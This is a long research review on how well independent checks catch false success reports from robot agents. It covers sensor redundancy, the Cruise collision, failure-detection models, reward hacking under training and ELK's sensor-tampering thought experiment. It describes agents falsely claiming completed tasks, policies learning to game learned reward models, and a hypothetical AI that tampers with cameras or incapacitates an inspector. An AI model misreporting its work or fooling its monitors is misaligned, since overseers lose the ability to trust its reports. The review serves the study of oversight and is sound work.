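The number of faults a monitor is guaranteed to identify depends heavily on how reliably its tests fail when something is wrong. The monitor that Antonante and colleagues built for a real driving system could identify up to five faults if every test failed whenever anything it covered was wrong. If a test could also pass when everything it covered was wrong, the number fell to three. If a test could pass whenever there was any fault, it fell to zero. As an example of a test that passes when it shouldn't, they describe comparing two image classifiers trained on similar data,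 which can agree on the same wrong label.

When the guarantee fails, known error rates can still support a good guess. Suppose the wall camera contradicts 95% of false claims and 2% of true ones, and its errors are independent of the fresh judge's. If the judge accepts one of Claude Code's claims and the wall camera contradicts it, the probability that the claim is false is

$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.298 \times 0.95}{0.26 \times 0.298 \times 0.95 + 0.74 \times 0.954 \times 0.02} \approx 84\%$$

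The camera's rates are invented for the example. A real checker would have to measure them, and would have to return "undetermined" if 84% certainty wasn't enough.

The main method Antonante and colleagues tested does this kind of calculation for many faults at once. It learns how often each fault occurs, how often each test catches it and how often the test raises a false alarm, then searches for the most probable set of faults. They call it a factor graph, after the structure that holds these probabilities.

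The monitor ran on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator. Apollo finds obstacles separately with a camera, a lidar and a radar, then merges the results, which gives four lists of obstacles (the outputs). The monitor ran three tests on each of the six pairs of outputs, 18 in all. The first compared the number of obstacles in the area that both could cover. The second checked whether matching obstacles were within 2.5 m of each other, and the third checked whether they had the same label, such as "car" or "pedestrian". The simulator supplied the right answers. The table shows how accurately three methods identified faults in the outputs and in the programs that produced them (the modules).

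| Method | All faults | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Blame the less reliable channel | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Blame both channels | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The second method is a fixed ranking that the researchers set in advance, with the radar at the top and the camera at the bottom. It came within about a point of the factor graph overall and did better on modules. This is encouraging for anyone who has only two channels and a good idea of which one to trust, but the ranking would give the wrong answer whenever the radar was wrong.

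Accuracy also overstates how well the monitor detects faults, because it counts every fault correctly marked as absent. Antonante and colleagues report a recall of 67% for the factor graph, so it missed about a third of the real faults.

The factor graph did worse on the simpler question of whether anything was wrong than a rule that treats any failed test as a fault (76.7% against 89.1%), because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A checker for a robot's reports could reasonably use the simple rule. When two channels conflict, the checker would return "undetermined" and take another measurement before choosing which channel to trust.

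### A deer that two sensors missed

Antonante and colleagues also tested the factor graph on a scene absent from its training data, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera software didn't, so the test comparing them failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

Then the deer moved out of the radar's view and into the lidar's. The lidar software missed it too. The camera and lidar results both showed an empty road, so the test comparing them passed and the alarm stopped. The alarm started again when the deer returned to the radar's view.

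A camera and a lidar rely on little of the same physics, but in Apollo both feed learned detectors, and perhaps neither detector was trained on enough examples of deer. A majority vote would have made matters worse by overruling the radar whenever both detectors missed the deer.

Similarly, an image model and a program that finds objects in point clouds may both miss an unusual cup on a shelf, even though the depth readings include its surface. A test that needs no object detector, such as checking whether any surface has appeared above the shelf since the robot arrived, would be less likely to miss the cup.

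### Two channels in a driverless car

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has built a commercial strategy on the independence of its sensors. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) distinguishes sensors that complement each other from sensors that can replace each other. Many driverless cars merge camera, radar and lidar data into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye argues that such a car needs all its sensors to build that model, so none of them is a real backup.

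Its alternative has two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything relevant to driving and builds its own model of the surroundings. To make sure each could work alone, the company ran separate development fleets, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the result to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

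Mobileye also claims that keeping the channels separate makes safety much easier to demonstrate. *True Redundancy*, a company product page, gives the data needed for validation as hundreds of millions of hours for a merged system and tens of thousands of hours for each separate channel, with a multiplication sign between the two channels.

If the two channels fail independently, multiplying their error probabilities gives the chance that both fail together. Suppose each makes a dangerous error about once in 10,000 hours. The chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10,000 × 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of each channel's errors have a cause that also affects the other, such as a type of obstacle that neither has learned to detect, joint failures happen about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

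At one error per 10,000 hours, fewer than one error in 10,000 could have a shared cause if shared failures are to stay rarer than once in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving data alone would take about 30,000 errors by one channel with no matching error by the other. Collecting that many errors would take 300 million hours of driving, about as much as the method was supposed to avoid.

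Separate channels still help. In the example, the pair fails a hundred times less often than either channel alone, even with 1% of errors shared. Engineers can look for shared failures directly by testing both channels in heavy rain or with people lying in the road. But they can't work out how often the channels fail together from the hours each has driven alone, and Mobileye's two pages give no measurements of that. The phone analogy has the same problem, because two different phones both lose service when the local mast goes down.

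Shashua also says that if one channel fails, the car can drive safely on the other. That is plausible if a camera loses power, because the car can detect that directly. It is much less clear if one channel detects a pedestrian and the other doesn't, because there is no fault signal from either. The car can brake whenever either channel detects an obstacle, but it will sometimes stop needlessly. The decision is easier for a robot's checker because it can usually wait.

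### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The car had both lidar and cameras, but its software still produced a false account of what had happened.

A car with a human driver first hit the pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical causes, concluded that the software had tracked her correctly until then, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still struck her.

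The car's next move depended on how its software classified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car should stay where it is after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others. The software wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the pedestrian under it.

Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own location wrong. Carrier Management (2024) reported that once she had fallen, most of her body except her legs was out of the lidar's view. Her legs were also partly in view of one camera, but the software still didn't detect her, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

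One condition, a person lying very close to the car, therefore defeated both types of sensor. The lidar had little to measure, while the camera captured some evidence that the software didn't use. A third sensor that fed the same software might not have helped. The software had also stopped tracking the pedestrian after the first car hit her. It apparently didn't use its earlier record of a person being hit just ahead in the next lane when it classified the impact as a side collision.

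The case doesn't prove that a separate checker would have prevented the dragging. A checker that used the same lidar and cameras could have missed the pedestrian for the same reasons, and one that detected her would have had only moments to raise an alarm. The case shows more clearly the danger of acting without a check. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that pulling over was itself a safety measure, and it caused harm because it rested on a false belief about the scene. Staying still until somebody had looked would have been safe whether the impact was to the front or the side.

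Testing was also unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise later estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It fixed the fault with a software update, which it said would have kept the car stationary.

People could have provided the independent check. The contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Within minutes, the car had transmitted a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the car pulled over, according to a timeline in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*. Ten people who watched only that clip could all have missed the dragging and agreed that the car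 had hit someone and stopped. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a person to confirm remotely that it is safe to move.

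## Do the checks catch false reports in practice?

Checks catch some false reports, but fewer than one would expect from their measured accuracy. In the most direct experiment, accurate checks on a robot's individual actions left the number of false success claims almost unchanged. Models that judge whole attempts from images can catch more, but in tests across a wide range of robots and tasks, even the best was wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of using a separate depth sensor to check an agent's reports of finished tasks.

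### Checks on single actions

Bai and colleagues added checks to the two *RUIBench* interfaces that offer ready-made skills such as picking and placing. After each grasp or placement, a program used only the robot's own state and camera measurements to test whether the action had worked.

The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels and 94.5% of 524 simulator records. On the human-verified labels, they were much more accurate for grasps (97.3%, consistent with 72 of 74) than for placements (80.0%, consistent with 60 of 75). Grasps are probably easier to check because the gripper can measure the gap between its fingers, while checking a placement requires locating an object with a camera.

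The experiment had three conditions of 60 episodes each. In the first, the agent had no checks. In the second, it received a message whenever an action failed its check. In the third, the software also retried the failed action automatically. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 of 60 (73.3%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
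| Report failed actions | 44 of 60 (73.3%) | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry | 40 of 60 (66.7%) | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The agent made 14 false claims without checks, 13 with messages and 15 with retries. The percentages in the last column improve steadily, but the share fell with retries only because the robot failed more often. If the agent claimed every success it achieved, as both agents did in the main test, then 24% of its success claims were false without checks, 23% with messages and 27% with retries.

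Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that retries do harm. It also gives little reason to think they help. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp, perhaps because the robot often tried again with the same wrong estimate of the object's position.

A check on an action tests only whether the robot did what the agent commanded, so it can miss a false report that the whole task is done. In one *RUIBench* task, the robot watches a video that names a doll, then has to put that doll to bed. If the agent picks the wrong doll, the grasp and the placement can both pass their checks. If the agent forgets the last piece of a block house, it has no failed action to report. A domino can pass its placement check and then fall when the arm brushes it while pulling away. The checks also covered only grasping and placing, so a failed push or turn went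 unchecked.

The agent could also ignore the messages, because nothing stopped it from claiming success after a failed check. A task-level checker would compare the final scene with everything the task requires, and would block a claim of success until the scene met those requirements. Bai and colleagues recommend this kind of check. Their fresh judge is close to such a checker, but they ran it afterwards on saved images, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have responded if the judge had rejected its claim during the task.

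### Judging an attempt from images

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model of the same name to check a robot's work one step at a time. The model receives the task, a description of the step, and pictures from one or more cameras before and after the robot acts. It writes out its reasoning and then judges whether the step succeeded. It can also check a plan before the robot starts.

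Training such a model requires many examples of failure, which are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect on a real robot. Pacaud and colleagues made most of theirs from successful runs. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, for example by leaving the gripper open or making it miss the object. For real recordings, they either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the pictures, or replaced the final picture with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. The full set has more than 36,000 examples.

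Guardian was tested on three collections of real images that it hadn't trained on. One, RoboFail, comes from *REFLECT* (2023), a system that summarises a robot's sensor data so that a language model can explain a failure and help correct it. The table shows the share of verdicts on completed steps that were correct, for Guardian and for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Test collection | Examples | Guardian | GPT-4o |
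|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 153 | 86% | 80% |
| UR5-Fail | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| RoboVQA | 357 | 85% | 79% |

Guardian did no better than GPT-4o on UR5-Fail, the only one of the three collections in which a learned robot policy produced the failures by itself. In one example, the robot failed to pick up a plate, but Guardian judged the grasp successful.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested Guardian and 12 other models on a much wider range of attempts, 2,197 in total from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The paper scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model recognises. A model that always answers "failure" catches every false report but scores only 0.50, the same as guessing.

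The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Guardian scored 0.63, even though *FailBench* includes some examples from Guardian's own test collections. All five models built to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

The two papers disagree about whether special training helps. Pacaud and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on all three of their real collections. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the specially trained models did worse than the general models they were built from. Both results could be right if training on artificial failures teaches a model to recognise those kinds of failure but makes it worse at recognising others. The *FailBench* result is probably the better guide for choosing a checker, because a new kitchen is unlikely to resemble the training data.

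A model's score can vary a lot from test to test. Navasardyan and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on one set of robot recordings, but it scored 0.69 on *FailBench*. Newer models may well do better. GPT-6 Astra, the fresh judge in *RUIBench*, wasn't among the 13. Its *RUIBench* results work out to a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's, though those figures leave out the tasks that were hardest for it to judge.

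The models in *FailBench* were most reliable when they could tell success from failure by seeing which object had moved. They performed near chance when success depended on contact, and none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", a bias that would let false reports of success through. More reasoning didn't correct this, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning than right ones.

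A depth camera wouldn't settle all of these cases either, because a peg can stop a millimetre short of the bottom of its hole, and a typical depth error is much larger than that. Depth is more promising for errors of a few centimetres that don't show in a picture.

### What depth and extra views add

One experiment compares measured depth with images alone in a failure detector. For *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) recorded a Baxter robot as it pushed, placed, poured and stacked objects. A depth camera on its head recorded colour and depth, and a microphone on its body recorded sound. Of the 324 recordings, 173 showed failures. The researchers trained versions of one network, FINO-Net, on different combinations of these inputs.

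The table shows each version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The published recall figures are all consistent with a test set of 37 recordings, and the last column uses that number.

| Input | F1 score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.762 | 28 of 37 |
| Depth | 0.683 | 25 of 37 |
| Colour and depth | 0.769 | 28 of 37 |
| Sound | 0.664 | 24 of 37 |
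| Colour, depth and sound | 0.866 | 32 of 37 |

Adding depth to colour made almost no difference. Adding sound helped more, even though sound was the least accurate input alone. Inceoglu and colleagues explain that a microphone can pick up drops and collisions that the camera can't see. A less accurate check can still add a lot if it makes different mistakes from the others. However, a gain of four recordings out of 37 could be partly luck.

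This is only weak evidence against checking reports with depth. FINO-Net receives depth as an extra layer of the image and has to learn how to interpret the depth values from a few hundred recordings, instead of measuring distances such as the gap between a cup and a shelf. The depth readings also came from the same position as the colour images, so an arm that hid an object hid it in both. About a quarter of the failures were spills or overflows, which are hard to measure as changes in shape.

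The colour version may also have benefited from depth readings. Before choosing which frames to give the network, the researchers used depth readings to discard those in which the robot blocked its own view. If they did this for every version, the comparison understates the value of a depth sensor.

The small test set is another reason for caution. Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2020), in *FINO-Net*, reported 98.6% accuracy for an earlier version of the network on 229 recordings. The extended version was right about 86% of the time. The two tests may differ in more than size, but anyone relying on the first figure would have overestimated the second result.

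The evidence for extra viewpoints is stronger. Pacaud and colleagues compared one view with several, using the same type of model, and accuracy on completed steps rose from 72% to 83%, or about two fifths fewer errors. When they packed all the pictures into a single image, as some earlier systems do, accuracy rose only from 69% to 74%, probably because each view had less detail. These averages include datasets with only one camera, so the benefit may have been larger where there were several.

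In *FailBench*, cropping the pictures to the region that determines the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points, without any new sensor or training.

### Checks before the robot moves

The largest reported gain from 3D data comes from *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose system scores possible movements before the robot makes one, rather than checking the robot's reports. At each step, a vision-language-action model proposes eight movements. A second model, the verifier, scores each one separately, using an image, a depth map and the instruction. Before giving a score, it reasons about where the objects are and whether the movement would bring the task closer to completion. The robot then makes the movement with the highest score.

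In simulation, the robot completed 37.0% of tasks without a verifier, 42.0% with a verifier that had no 3D input, and 55.0% with the full system. On a real arm with a different action model, the figures were 58.3%, 63.6% and 72.3%. Adding 3D input raised completion by 13 points in simulation and about 9 on the real arm. Some of the verifier's components only work with 3D input, so the version without it lacked those components as well as the sensor data.

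It is also unclear whether the depth in the robot tests was measured. For the training data, Zhao and colleagues used a learned model to estimate depth from single images. They describe the real robot's cameras as RGB-D in one place and as RGB in another. If the depth maps in the robot tests were also estimates, they helped the robot choose its movements but added no independent evidence.

A score given before the robot moves is a prediction, even with perfect depth data. The robot can choose the best of eight movements and still drop the cup, and the score will stay the same. A high score therefore can't confirm a report that the cup is on the shelf.

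In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that rejecting bad actions may not be enough for a robot to finish its tasks. Their verifier checks short sequences of movements, and the robot's model proposes a new sequence when one is rejected. The verifier wrongly passed only 2% of the sequences labelled invalid, but the robot's success rate in simulation rose only from 30.8% to 37.6%. The labels came largely from another model's estimate of how promising each sequence was, and after a rejection the robot's model still has to propose a better sequence.

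*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) turns the conditions of a task into programs that check distances and angles while the robot works, to detect failures that are about to happen as well as ones that already have. If a robot is carrying a lobster in a pan, a steep tilt of the pan means the lobster may slide out, and a large distance between the two means it already has. The distance test could also check the agent's final report, provided the program ran it again at the end on data that didn't come from the agent.

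### The cost of false alarms

A checker can also reject reports that are true. If it wrongly rejects 5% of them, it stops 50 of every 1,000 good runs. That rate is realistic, since the fresh judge in *RUIBench* wrongly rejected 4.6% of Claude Code's true completions.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as the robot gets better. Let f be the share of success claims that are false, d the share of false claims the checker rejects, and a the share of true claims it rejects. The share of its rejections that are right is

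$$\frac{f\,d}{f\,d + (1-f)\,a}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 success claims and a checker that rejects 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones.

| Claims that are false | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 208 | 37 | 85% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

If 26% of reports are false, about the rate for Claude Code in *RUIBench*, the checker is clearly worth having as long as a false alarm is no worse than a missed failure. If only 2% are false, three out of four rejections are mistakes, and the checker is worth using only if a missed failure does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to justify for a robot that hands out medicine but harder for one that tidies toys. People who get mostly false alarms may also stop responding to them.

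Checking every action makes the problem of false alarms worse. If a task has ten checked actions, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of perfect runs will set off at least one.

The harm depends on what the robot does next. Pacaud and colleagues connected three versions of their verifier to a real robot, which replanned or retried a step when the verifier reported a failure. They ran three tasks under normal conditions and again while a person moved or swapped objects. The table shows totals across the three tasks.

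| Verifier | Normal conditions | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General model, no failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, no written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Under normal conditions, the robot did slightly worse with the untrained verifier than with none. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Pacaud and colleagues attribute it to the verifier being poor at telling success from failure. If the verifier wrongly reports a failure, the robot may pick up a well-placed cup and drop it. With interference, the same verifier helped a lot, because there were many more real failures to catch.

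A second look is safer than a retry because it leaves the cup where it is. If a second look has an independent 5% chance of repeating the false alarm, the number of stopped runs falls from 50 to two or three. But if a moved camera caused the false alarm, the second look will probably repeat the error.

### Delay, hardware and upkeep

A check on a finished task runs once, so a delay of a few seconds rarely matters. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per verdict on a data-centre graphics processor. A version that skips the written reasoning takes 0.68 seconds, and its accuracy on completed steps is 81% instead of 83%. Checking every step of a ten-step task would add 43 seconds with reasoning or about 7 without.

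Checks on proposed movements run far more often. With one GPU, *VeriSpace* raises the time per step from 0.21 to 0.62 seconds, so 100 steps take 62 seconds instead of 21. Generating eight proposals takes most of that time, and scoring them takes 0.15 seconds. With eight GPUs in parallel, 100 steps take 28 seconds. Sun and colleagues report about 0.18 seconds for each sequence their verifier tests.

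The arithmetic in a geometric test takes very little time. Finding the objects in the image and waiting for them to settle probably take longer.

A learned checker costs little per verdict, but more if its GPU is kept on standby all day. Bai and colleagues price an H200, a GPU similar to the one Guardian ran on, at $2.68 an hour. A 4.3-second verdict would therefore cost about a third of a cent, while a full day of standby would cost $64. Sharing one GPU between several robots would reduce the cost per robot, as long as they didn't all finish their tasks at the same moment.

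Many research robots already have suitable depth cameras. The robot in the Guardian experiments had three, although the verifier used only images. In the real-robot tests for *RUIBench*, a separate camera recorded every episode, but its footage was used only for figures and videos and was never shown to the agent. A depth camera in that position could have been used to check the agent's reports.

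The cameras need ongoing calibration. If a knock tilts a camera and the checker relies on a stored plan of the shelf, the checker may reject one true report after another until someone notices. An average false-alarm rate of 5% can therefore combine long periods with few false alarms and a few days with many. Measuring a marker on the shelf before each task would catch many of these faults and take only one extra reading.

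"Undetermined" answers also take time to resolve. Guardian, FINO-Net and the judges in *FailBench* could only answer success or failure, so their results don't show how often a checker would answer "undetermined" if it could. Suppose a checker returns "undetermined" for 150 of 1,000 reports, and the robot takes a second view of each of those scenes, which takes 10 seconds and settles 100 of them. The extra views take 25 minutes of robot time, and a person still has to look at the other 50 scenes.

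The third answer, "undetermined", may be worth that effort if it replaces false alarms. Suppose the arm blocked the view in 30 of the checker's 50 false alarms. If the checker answered "undetermined" in those cases and took another picture, it would wrongly stop only 20 good runs at the first check, and most of the other 30 would lose 10 seconds each.

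## Do the checks survive an agent that is trained to pass them?

A checker that works well in an audit can fail badly once developers use it to train the agent. In an audit, the agent is already trained, and its mistakes don't depend on the checker. A robot that drops one cup in ten does so whether or not a depth camera is pointed at it. But if developers reward the agent whenever the checker accepts its work, training strengthens any behaviour that led to acceptance, including behaviour that leaves the cup in the wrong place.

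### A test that measures only height

If a checker tests on(cup, shelf) by measuring only the height of the cup's base, it will also accept a cup that the gripper is holding in front of the shelf with its base at shelf height.

Before training, the robot puts the cup on the shelf in 20 of 100 attempts, ends up holding it at shelf height in 5, and drops it in 75. An audit would accept 25 attempts, 5 of them wrongly.

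Developers then train the robot on the checker's verdicts. Many training methods balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the robot's original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each outcome is

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where r is the reward for that outcome, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so stronger training. Suppose the reward also favours speed. A dropped cup earns 0, a cup on the shelf earns 0.90, and a held cup earns 0.95 because the robot saves time by not letting go.

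| Training | On the shelf | Held at shelf height | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Gentle (β = 0.3) | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Strong (β = 0.05) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Very strong (β = 0.01) | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Gentle training more than triples the success rate but also quadruples the number of false passes. With very strong training, the checker accepts every attempt, even though the robot is still holding the cup in nearly all of them.

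The checks' error rates before training are a poor guide to their error rates on the trained robot. In an audit, two independent judges might both accept only 9% of an agent's false claims, but training the agent on their verdicts makes the kinds of false claims they accept more common.

### Robots that learned to satisfy a reward model

The same thing happens with real reward models. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's work from camera images and the instruction. They measured the true outcome from the simulator's state, which Robometer did not receive. They then ran the trained policies (the models that choose the movements) on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

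| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's true outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task, but it also nearly tripled how often the real arm opened the wrong drawer. (An attempt counts as "wrong drawer" only if the robot also failed to open the right one.)

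Robometer had looked accurate enough beforehand because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all the attempts it could replace. Robometer gave an average reward of 0.64 for opening the right drawer and 0.61 for opening the wrong one, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, so both outcomes became more common. In separate experiments with stronger optimisation, wrong-drawer attempts came to dominate and successes became rarer, as in the lower rows of the cup example.

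This rule gives developers a test to run before training. They run the starting policy, label each outcome, score every attempt with the proposed reward, and compare the average scores for the different outcomes. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, few enough to label the videos by hand, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of their main studies, and seven of the nine were made before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube but could also reach a similar-looking decoy. The rule predicted that training would favor the decoy in one of three arrangements of the cubes. There, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, that share fell to zero.

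They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, the software put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned an average score of 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 over all attempts, because the new images showed that drawer as it was at the start. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

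A geometric checker would probably not have made Robometer's mistake. The right drawer had to open by at least 54 mm, far more than a typical depth error, and a plan of the cabinet would show which drawer had moved. But a geometric test can also pass a failed task. The simulated check that passed a computer mouse still in the gripper used a simple rule about position, and a robot trained on that rule would have earned no extra reward for letting go.

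*SOLE-R1* (2026) describes a similar problem with learned rewards, in robot training where the only reward is a model's estimate of progress from video. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini made the estimate, most failures occurred because the robot found behaviour that raised it without completing the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave credit when the robot had only moved close to an object or lined up with it. A distance measurement from another angle could plausibly help with the last two errors.

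*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that vision-language models often detect success too early, and warns that false rewards can lead a robot towards scenes where the task only looks finished. To address this, it uses a few demonstrations to adjust the wording of the model's instruction before training. *WoVR+* (2026) raises the same concern about robots that practise inside a learned video model, which may show a success that the movements wouldn't physically produce. The paper gives this concern as a motivation for its design, which is weaker evidence than the measurements in *CriticHack*.

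### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why adding more sensors might not be enough against a much more capable system.

In one thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A learned model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of, and carries it out. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video can look the same in both cases, and many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow.

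If $A_i$ is the set of scenes that sensor i accepts, the scenes that pass every sensor are

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Adding a sensor can shrink the set of false scenes that pass every check, but it can't enlarge it. In the cup example, a test of horizontal position rules out a cup held in front of the shelf, a test of the gripper's distance rules out one held above the board, and a scale rules out an empty shelf. But a different cup of the same shape and weight still passes all three tests. Training or planning can find any false scene that still gives every sensor an acceptable reading.

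Christiano and colleagues recommend setting up many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. People could only learn by experience whether the sensors are sufficient, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Sending a person to look might not help either, because in their worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

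"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses how to get the truth from the prediction model. To predict that a camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The paper proposes training a second part, the "reporter", to use the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those scenes. A "direct translator" reports what the model has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters.

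Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to separate the two. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to trick the others and then labels the result truthfully. But a reporter that simulated a more careful observer could also pass that test and still miss tampering that no person would understand. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to have a solution, but if they had to deal with such a system at short notice, they would train several different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

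### Replies to the vault problem

The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 main prizes, but that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

One proposal was to hold back some sensors. The model would never have to predict their readings, but people would see those readings before answering questions. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that a capable model might notice the extra sensors or guess where people would put them. The human simulator could then predict those readings too and give the answer a person with all the sensors would give.

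Another proposal was to run new experiments after the event, such as taking an X-ray of the room, but the AI could also have tampered with the equipment that records the result. A fake may also take a long time to expose. Suppose that tampering for 10N + 100 steps produces a fake that takes N steps to expose. A 200-step fake then takes 10 steps to expose, but a 3,100-step fake takes 300. The 3,100-step fake would seem safer than an honest scene, because an AI could make the honest scene look suspicious with only 200 steps of new tampering.

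The post argues that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. With today's robot arms, a scale that wasn't used in training would probably catch many of the false placements that fool a camera, because a robot that has learned to fool the camera by holding a cup at shelf height hasn't learned to fool a scale. The post's argument becomes stronger as systems get better at predicting how people will check them.

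The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether it is always possible to distinguish two causes that produce the same readings, such as a real diamond and a tampered camera. It also discusses four possible ways to solve sensor tampering even if this is not always possible.

### Tests of tampering detection

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies part of this problem experimentally. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. The benchmark uses text and code rather than robots. The researchers constructed the false cases themselves, and no AI in the benchmark learned to tamper.

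One of the four datasets is a small version of the vault. Each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes "Diamond". In one false case, all three measurements pass even though the robber has taken the diamond, because the robber left an equally hard rock and the protector rewrote the code that reports the shine and the description.

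Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones. The data has a trusted part, where the programs are simple and the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where some measurements are wrong but aren't labeled as wrong. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. In 10% of the untrusted ones, all three measurements pass even though the diamond is gone.

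Their most promising method uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the hardness test passes but the description doesn't mention a diamond, something has probably interfered with the measurements. They train a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations in these cases from its activations on trusted examples. They hope that signs of partial tampering also appear when the tampering is complete and all the measurements agree.

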